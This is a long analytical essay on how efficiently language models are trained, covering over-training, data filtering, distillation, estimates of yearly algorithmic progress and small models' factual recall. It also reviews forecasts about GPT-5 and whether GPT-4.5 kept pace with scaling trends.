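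Developers of the largest models seem to over-train them heavily. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times over-trained, to save compute when the models are used and during reinforcement learning, where they have to generate huge numbers of attempts. They give no source for the figure.

### Better text

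Developers can also improve the training text. Web pages contain a lot of advertising, duplicates and broken formatting, and a small model has little capacity to spare for them. Developers remove duplicates, train classifiers to pick out useful pages, and adjust the mix of subjects. They also use synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training, such as a web page rewritten as a textbook exercise.

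Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. They trained small models on different combinations of public text collections and public recipes for building and training a model, both dating from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave the same score as the 2019 text with a twelfth of the compute. The newest model recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7.

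These numbers probably exaggerate the importance of data for large models. As Patel and Han point out, a large network can absorb mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a long training run has to repeat it dozens of times. Model research may also have helped mainly by keeping enormous training runs from breaking down, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure. Their results may be a better guide to small models, where filtering matters most.

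### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a smaller "student" learns to match those probabilities. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "tractor" almost nothing, the student learns from one sentence what might otherwise take many. In a simpler version, the student trains on answers the teacher wrote.

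An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

### Architectures and optimizers

A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, since the chips still have to hold all the experts. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combined this design with a compressed record of the earlier tokens a model keeps track of while it writes, and with training to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Epoch AI credits these techniques with making DeepSeek-V3 the best open pre-trained model of its time, using a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best.

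Optimizers have improved too. Beren Millidge writes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the new optimizer Muon was starting to replace AdamW, the longtime standard. He thought such changes were beginning to matter more than in 2022–2024, when developers mostly scaled up models and data.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this figure along with a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

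The December 2025 estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is higher, but also very uncertain. The researchers first looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes with the same recipe, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. On their scale, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 a year that compute did not explain, so the yearly gain is

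e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the first number. The original Llama models give 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. Among 29 open base models tested on five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase per year. In one of the paper's examples, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

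This "densing law" is a poor measure of training efficiency because the reference model always trains on one trillion tokens. A developer can raise a small model's density by over-training it on 15 trillion, without finding a better method. The law is a better guide to how quickly models become cheaper to run.

| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | Compute to reach a given loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
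| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute to reach a given capability | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Compute, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han | Compute to reach a given score, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters to reach given scores | about 12 | not given |

Some of these differences come from measuring different things. Patel and Han left out post-training and most synthetic data, and their models were tiny. But the methods are also fragile. Some estimates draw a line through models that reached the same score with less and less compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that monthly rate over a year gives a 244-million-fold (5¹²) reduction in compute. The statistical models avoid this problem, but Ho's study assumed that all developers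 have equally good methods at the same time. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the true rate could therefore be up to nine times slower.

I would trust only the rough estimate that the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of a few each year. If it falls by even a factor of 3 each year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4's estimated compute) using about a thirtieth of that compute.

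### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's estimate implies between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts included, the total stayed below 100.

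To explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage, the ratio of compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss, by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss was lowered.

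They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 scaling law | 352 |
| From the 2020 law's split of parameters and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with compute and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that well-funded developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do, and that progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

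The extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still had to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17 to about 2.2 million.

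Most of the scale-dependent gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which developers did years ago, and this is a bigger problem for the general claim. The team also tested a transformer without the post-2017 improvements, and its loss fell with an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The newer improvements they tested therefore help small and large training runs about equally. Chinchilla's correction matters more at large scale, because the 2020 rule gets further from the best split as compute grows, but that is also a one-time gain.

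Other results at small scale disagree. Patel and Han found a combined gain of about 15 times over six years at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which fits slow progress at that size. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. People have competed to train GPT-2-sized networks as quickly as possible, so some of that gain may come from tricks that work only for this target.

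"Small scale" here also means little training compute, and a model with few parameters can still be trained with a lot of it. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than training Chinchilla took. If some improvements work only in large training runs, a heavily over-trained small model may still benefit from them.

There is good evidence that the switch to transformers helped more at larger scale, but much weaker evidence that recent improvements do. Epoch AI points out that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, a pattern more easily explained by better data than by algorithms that help more at larger scale.

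### Magic's claim

Magic, a company developing models for coding and AI research, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its pre-training recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open base models. The company reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million.

These figures come from Magic itself, which measured loss on private code, recent research papers and solutions to private math problems, after removing any text that overlapped with its training data. It reports a 48-fold advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro on code, 127-fold on the math solutions and 21-fold on math papers. Magic had another company, Fireworks, check the results for the rival models, but this doesn't verify Magic's own. Lower loss on code or papers also doesn't guarantee that the finished model will program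 better.

The comparison also counts only training compute. If DeepSeek over-trained its model to make it cheaper to serve, part of the gap reflects a different goal rather than a worse method. The newest open models are also more efficient than some of those in the comparison. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would reduce Magic's lead on code from 31-fold over K2 to about 12-fold over K3. That would still be a remarkable result for a small company if outsiders confirmed it.

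Magic achieved this partly by choosing what its model should be good at. It says it gives less priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people, which would be harder to do with a general-purpose model.

### Small models know fewer facts

A model can learn one procedure for addition and use it on any numbers, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that experiments put the storage capacity of language models at about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold at most about 2 to 3.6 gigabytes of facts, even if it stored nothing else. The founding year of a university takes about 9 bits to store if it could be any of the last 500 years, and better training cannot reduce that number.

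Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number of active parameters, as one would expect if all the experts store facts.

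If the densing law held for facts, models of a given size should have gained about 15 points a year on this test. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was only about 1.6 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So better training has improved small models' reasoning much more than their recall of facts.

Li's choice of questions somewhat exaggerates the effect of size. He sorted them using six models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But he also cites earlier work on one model family, BLOOM, in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of size. The lack of improvement over time is harder to explain by the choice of questions, although developers may have filtered out trivia on purpose.

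Longer reasoning helps only a little. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without it, the average gain was 2.3 points, and there was no gain on the most obscure questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, gained 17 points, perhaps because reasoning helped it recall facts it had stored.

A search engine can fill many of these gaps, but it helps less when the model doesn't know what to search for. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't look it up by name, and I expect small models to have the same problem.

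### Rare and unfamiliar tasks

There is less evidence about skills than about facts. Benchmarks mostly cover common subjects, and developers choose training text partly by whether it raises benchmark scores. A small model can therefore match a larger one on benchmarks and still do worse elsewhere.

The Pile, one of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment, includes medical papers, legal opinions, computer code and patents. It scored much worse than a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so they didn't test most of what the Pile taught. A developer who picked text by this score would have discarded the legal and medical material. Developers of small models have to make more of these choices, because a small model has less room for text that is rarely useful.

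It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Epoch AI thinks that tuning for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of the measured gains, because models generalise to some extent. The gap can be wide when a test covers rare material. On the second-hardest level of Li's test, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of questions correctly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 17% without reasoning and 46% with it. Li's method of sorting the questions makes this level especially hard for open models, so the true difference is probably smaller.

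### Larger and cheaper models on sale in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so buyers can compare only tier and price, which are poor proxies for size. A model may be cheap because it has few active parameters, because it writes short answers, or because the company accepts a lower profit.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, the best model it has released. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still ranked first at the time on an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Astra scored about the same as Fable and cost less per task, but it cost 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to run on the same tasks.

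We can infer very little about the models' sizes from that 50% difference in cost per task. A model that costs three times as much per token but writes half as many tokens also costs 50% more per task. Two models with a small difference in price per task may therefore differ greatly in parameter count or hardly at all.

Li estimates a model's size from how many facts it knows. This gives about 3.5 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 580 billion for its cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, though the likely ranges overlap (1.1 to 11.2 trillion and 0.18 to 1.9 trillion). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 240 billion, which Li attributes to the model often declining to answer when unsure. The method can suggest that one model is much larger than another, but it can't show how much of a difference in ability comes from size.

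### Do small models depend on large ones?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. He says today's training makes models memorise the internet, which mixes examples of good thinking with a great many facts. Large models can help rewrite this material into better training text, with each generation preparing the data for the next. He expects that a network as small as GPT-2, trained on the perfect text, would be a strong model by today's standards, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry. Li's results fit this last prediction well.

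If this is right, some of the gains in small models come from scale. Developers first train a large model, then leave its compute out when they count the small model's. Suppose a large teacher model takes 100 units of compute to train and each small student takes 3. If the teacher has only one student, that student takes 103 units in total. If it has 50 students, the teacher adds only 2 units to each, for a total of 5 per student. Distillation therefore saves compute when many models share a teacher, or when the developer would have trained the teacher anyway.

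A large model can be useful for training smaller ones even if its own release disappoints. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the release of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of February 2025, was widely seen as disappointing. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, which would mean the larger model contributed to o3's success, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

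Developers may also need large training runs to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Magic says the same of tricks from the competitions to train GPT-2-sized networks quickly. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, since this training needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right.

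Still, many of the gains don't need a larger teacher. Over-training needs only more text, and a mixture of experts changes the model's design. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain came mostly from selecting better pages from public web crawls, and they did not study how to generate synthetic data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded models known to be distilled and still found a sixfold gain each year, although some models that learned from another's output must have been missed.

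Distillation also doesn't always produce an especially good small model. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models (pruning removes parameters from a finished network) usually had lower density than the originals. A developer may choose distillation because it is quick and cheap, even if a well-trained small model could do better.

The argument that small models depend on larger ones is strongest for abilities that only the largest models have. As Epoch AI explains, if a developer's biggest training run is 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can make that level of ability cheaper, but it can't produce a better model than 10²⁵ FLOP allows. Reinforcement learning can help a student model surpass its teacher on tasks where a program can check the answers, because the student can learn from its own successes. If developers stopped building larger models today, I would expect small ones to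 keep improving for some time, especially at mathematics and programming. They would have much more trouble catching up on rare knowledge, which takes up space in the model however good the teacher is.

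## What did forecasters expect of GPT-5, and why?

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's on 7 August 2025, people on both sides of the dispute treated GPT-5 as the test of whether another large increase in size would bring gains as the last two had. Most forecasts were vague remarks without numbers, so they are hard to score.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the most detailed case for a large leap in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in raw training compute and in the efficiency of training methods. Effective compute is the product of the two. He also described a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning techniques that make a base model's existing abilities usable, such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and training on human feedback. He found unhobbling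 hard to express in the same unit and left it out of the count.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| More efficient methods | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He therefore expected another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute to bring another jump of that size, to models that could do the work of an AI researcher. He predicted that AI systems would outpace college graduates sooner, by 2025 or 2026.

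GPT-5 is a test of only the first half of this forecast. On Aschenbrenner's trend lines, raw compute and efficiency each grow about threefold a year. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, raw compute would therefore grow about 16 times and effective compute about 250 times. His figures for GPT-2 to GPT-4 cover two generations, so one generation corresponds to a 180- to 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. His method thus implied roughly a full generation's improvement by August 2025, with far less than 100 times GPT-4's raw compute.

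He relied heavily on the poor record of sceptics. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The best score rose from about 5% to 50%, above the top of the range they had predicted. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, but GPT-4 got an A two months later.

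That record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will never do something, but it can't be used to predict how much ability the next tenfold increase will add. Neither can the school comparison, since nobody has measured the distance from preschooler to high-school student and the distance from high-school student to researcher on the same scale. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, which the original GPT-3 lacked. Aschenbrenner himself cites an OpenAI result in which such training improved a small model's ratings as much as a hundredfold increase in size. Some of what impressed people about GPT-4 therefore came from a one-time gain that more compute would not repeat.

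Aschenbrenner took one obstacle seriously, a shortage of training text. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while a large crawl of the web held perhaps 30 trillion after duplicates were removed, and repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. He wrote that progress would plateau without new methods, but he guessed that the laboratories would get around the shortage with synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

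Three months before o1, he also suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct themselves over long stretches of reasoning. Extrapolating from the board game Hex, he thought 10,000 times more inference-time compute might improve a model as much as 1,000 times more pre-training compute. So a GPT-5 that improved mainly by reasoning for longer would still partly confirm his forecast.

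### Altman for and against

Both sides could quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In April 2023 he told an audience at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Musto, 2023, *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*). According to the news site The Decoder, he compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Clock speed is now almost irrelevant to the power of a phone's chip, and he thought parameter counts were becoming a similarly poor guide to a model's performance.

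Thompson's chronology *GPT-5* (2026) includes notes from a June 2023 discussion with Altman. According to the notes, OpenAI's internal data still followed the scaling laws, but models would probably double or triple in size each year instead of growing by many orders of magnitude. Over the nearly two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that rate gives a model 5 to 14 times the size of GPT-4. If the training text grew in proportion, as the Chinchilla results recommend, training compute would be 28 to 195 times GPT-4's. The best-known remark about the end of giant models is therefore compatible with a GPT-5 trained on 100 times GPT-4's compute.

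Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman he expected the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 to match the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3. He stressed that GPT-5 would be smarter in general, not just at narrow tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Discusses GPT-5, Sora, and the Road to AGI*. That summer he predicted a "significant leap forward" but cautioned, "We don't know yet", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*.

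Altman gave little reasoning for his forecasts. In November 2023, he told the Financial Times that predicting a model's new abilities before training it was a "fun guessing game". In March 2024, he told Korean reporters that he saw no limits to GPT models, given enough compute. His forecast of an equal gap deserves some weight because he knew OpenAI's plans better than any outside forecaster, but it should be discounted because his company depended on investors' expectations.

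Thompson also collects remarks from other insiders, who were more specific. In June 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that GPT-4's generation could handle high-school exams and that the new models he was seeing might pass the qualifying exams for a PhD. In August, Mikhail Parakhin, another Microsoft executive, wrote that a meaningful improvement needed a model at least 20 times bigger. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in October that the next model would be an order of magnitude bigger. Parakhin's and Friar's figures refer loosely to size, and neither gave a number for training compute. An increase of 10 or 20 times in compute would be much smaller than outsiders expected, but the same increase in parameters, with training text growing in proportion, would take 100 to 400 times the compute.

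### The sceptics

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* adds that he acknowledged that "many good people" at OpenAI, including Altman, disagreed, and said he could be wrong. His claim is easy to check, but he gave little explanation for it.

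The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued since before GPT-4 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Aschenbrenner replied that GPT-3 had overcome the limits Marcus described after GPT-2, and that GPT-4 had overcome those he described after GPT-3. This record gives reason to doubt Marcus's judgement of what the next model would be unable to do. It is weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because a model can overcome a particular limit and still cost far more than the improvement is worth.

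### The disappointing training runs of late 2024

The sceptics' best evidence came from employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, who told reporters in late 2024 that their companies' next large models were falling short of expectations. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the reports, OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than hoped, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its family.

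The story about Orion is less discouraging than it sounds. When a training run is a quarter done, finishing it only quadruples the compute, which on a logarithmic scale is less than a third of a hundredfold increase. Some extra improvement should come at the end, when the learning rate shrinks, but there is no reason to expect the last three-quarters of a run to deliver a whole GPT generation of progress.

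Orion was also a smaller step than its critics assumed. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and the reference page *GPT-4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump". If ability rises steadily with each tenfold increase, Orion, at half a GPT step, should have improved on GPT-4 by about half as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3. Believers in scaling should therefore also have predicted a smaller improvement than the previous one.

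The reports still count as evidence, because the employees presumably knew how large the run was and were disappointed anyway. A Wall Street Journal account from December 2024, which Thompson excerpts, attributes much of the disappointment to data. OpenAI began a large run in May 2024, and partway through, its researchers found that the text was less varied than they had thought. Smaller trial runs had not revealed the problem, and starting again would have cost too much, so the researchers looked for more varied text while training continued. A six-month run cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, synthetic data had not solved the shortage either, because it made Orion too similar to earlier models.

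The research firm SemiAnalysis rejected the pessimistic reading. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had kept it private to generate training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's outputs. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, thought both accounts could be true. He noted that OpenAI was charging $200 a month for its most powerful version of o1, so customers would evidently pay for a much better model. If Anthropic or OpenAI had such a model, he argued, the company would have sold it at a high price.

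Lee's inference is reasonable but not decisive, because a company short of chips may earn more by running a smaller model for many customers than a huge one for a few. His argument is evidence that Claude 3.5 Opus was not spectacular, but much weaker evidence that it improved less than its size predicted.

Company leaders disagreed in public. Altman wrote that "there is no wall", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei saw no evidence of levelling off, though he said it could happen at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own laboratory, said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that it now mattered more to scale "the right thing". In December 2024 he said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. Lee recalls that Sutskever had earlier, as OpenAI's chief scientist, called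 the data situation "still quite good". Sutskever made no prediction about GPT-5, and his argument about pretraining left room for a large improvement by some other method.

### What both sides took for granted

Nearly everyone in this debate assumed that GPT-5 would be the next giant model. According to Lee, when GPT-4 came out, many people expected OpenAI to train a much larger successor within a couple of years, probably call it GPT-5, and get a dramatic improvement. Going by earlier GPT versions, "much larger" meant about 100 times the training compute. Optimists expected that increase to bring another large improvement, while sceptics expected little. Neither forecast applies to a GPT-5 trained with a much smaller increase in compute.

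OpenAI could give the name GPT-5 to any kind of system, and it repeatedly warned that it might. Thompson records three such statements by Altman. In September 2024, Altman said the company had considered calling o1 "GPT-5". In Tokyo in early February 2025, he described GPT-3 and GPT-4 as products of pre-training and said GPT-5 would use reinforcement learning. Ten days later, he announced that the big pre-trained model would be called GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 would be a system combining many of OpenAI's technologies, including o3.

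So for the six months before the release, anyone following OpenAI closely had reason to drop the 100-times assumption. Public attention nevertheless stayed on the size of the leap. The day before the launch, Reuters asked in *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* (2025) whether the step up from GPT-4 would match OpenAI's earlier ones. Two people who had tested GPT-5 were impressed by its coding, science and mathematics but thought the leap was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Their early impressions are useful, but they couldn't show whether scaling had failed, because neither tester is reported to have said how much compute the model took.

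### Three questions to score

"Will GPT-5 be a large leap?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

**How much training compute did GPT-5 use, compared with GPT-4?** The convention implied that GPT-5 would use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner's trend implied about 16 times as much. The total should include the compute used for reinforcement learning, which may no longer be negligible.

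**How much did ability rise for each tenfold increase in compute?** This is the question on which believers in scaling and sceptics really disagree. With any fixed measure of ability, the calculation is

gain per tenfold increase = (new score − old score) / log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 used 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and scored 20 points higher, a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-5 then used five times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 12 points higher, its total gain would be smaller, but its gain per tenfold increase would be larger, at about 17 points. Better data, reasoning training or longer answers could explain the larger gain per tenfold increase, so it wouldn't prove that size had become more valuable. The measure is also unreliable when two models used nearly the same compute, because it then divides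 by almost zero.

Altman's forecast compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, but by August 2025 users could already choose o3 and many other newer models. The improvement they saw depended on how much better GPT-5 was than the best of these. For example, if GPT-5 scored 20 points above GPT-4 but an earlier release had already gained 17 of those points, Altman could be right about the total while users saw an improvement of only three points. For a fair comparison, GPT-4 should also be measured against its immediate predecessor, GPT-3.5, which was less than a year older by Aschenbrenner's account. Even over that short interval, scores on many exams rose from well below the median human test-taker to near the top.

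## Was GPT-5 a large leap or a scaled-up GPT-4?

OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5 probably had the smaller training run. GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, answered without reasoning at length first, so it is the closest thing to a test of what more pre-training does by itself.

### What ten times the compute bought

OpenAI has never said how much compute GPT-4.5 took. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls it the company's largest language model and claims a more than tenfold improvement on GPT-4's "computational efficiency", which doesn't mean ten times the compute. But the engineers had been aiming for a tenfold jump, and the estimated hardware is consistent with one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run took between 1.2 ×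 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 27 times as much as GPT-4.

The model was very expensive to use. Lockwood, who keeps a reference page on it, lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which are 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives these results:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
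|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

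GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It did especially well on factual questions, as expected of a larger network. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it got 78% right, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for the reasoning model o1. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's, though only in 57% to 63% of comparisons.

But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much, did far better than GPT-4.5 at science, mathematics and bug fixing. Altman had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI still claimed in its announcement that every tenfold increase in compute brings new capabilities, while the system card, published the same day, said GPT-4.5 added no new frontier capabilities beyond those of earlier reasoning models. Both statements can be true if smaller models had already gained the same abilities in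 another way, which is roughly what the table shows for mathematics.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5, it said it was still deciding whether to keep offering the model to developers in the long term, because it used so much compute. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would retire it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster". Lockwood called the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws.

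### Did GPT-4.5 fall short of the trend?

A product can disappoint people and still perform as well as a scaling law predicts. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tested whether this was true of GPT-4.5 by using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out within eight months of each other, so differences in training methods should be fairly small. The essay fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for these models, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and compared the prediction with GPT-4.5's actual scores. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

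This is a better test than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, because it estimates what compute alone should have added, but it has several weaknesses. The largest Llama model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the essay's figure for GPT-4.5 is 2.5 × 10²⁶, so the curve has to extend to about 6.6 times the compute of the largest model in the data. GPT-4.5 also came out later than the Llama models and used newer methods. If those methods were better, a model that only matched the old trend would have gained less from its compute than the trend predicts. The essay partly addresses this with a second calculation, which starts from GPT-4, assumes that methods became four times as efficient each year, and gets very similar results. But post-training also changes benchmark scores, and as a commenter on the essay pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI can test the models without it.

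A similar calculation by Epoch AI gives a less favourable answer. When a model's compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently by this method. If the true figure is 2.5 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5 scored like a model with about a quarter of its compute. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of 5, so the shortfall could be estimation error. Some of the reference models are also more efficient than Llama 3, which lowers the estimate. Still, the two results together support only the weaker conclusion that GPT-4.5 was somewhere near the trend.

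METR's 50% time horizon offers another rough check, and it shows no sign that pre-training suddenly stopped working. METR estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes for an early version of GPT-4.5, compared with 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 on the task suite used at the time. The horizon therefore grew between five and six times with a tenfold increase in compute. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it grew 36-fold on roughly 70 times the compute, or about 7-fold for each tenfold increase. However, the 30-minute figure comes from quick experiments, and GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in methods.

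### How GPT-5 was built

GPT-5 launched as a system in which one model answered quickly, another reasoned at length, and a router chose between them for each question. The forecaster Peter Wildeford described it in his launch review, *GPT-5*, as essentially two models glued together.

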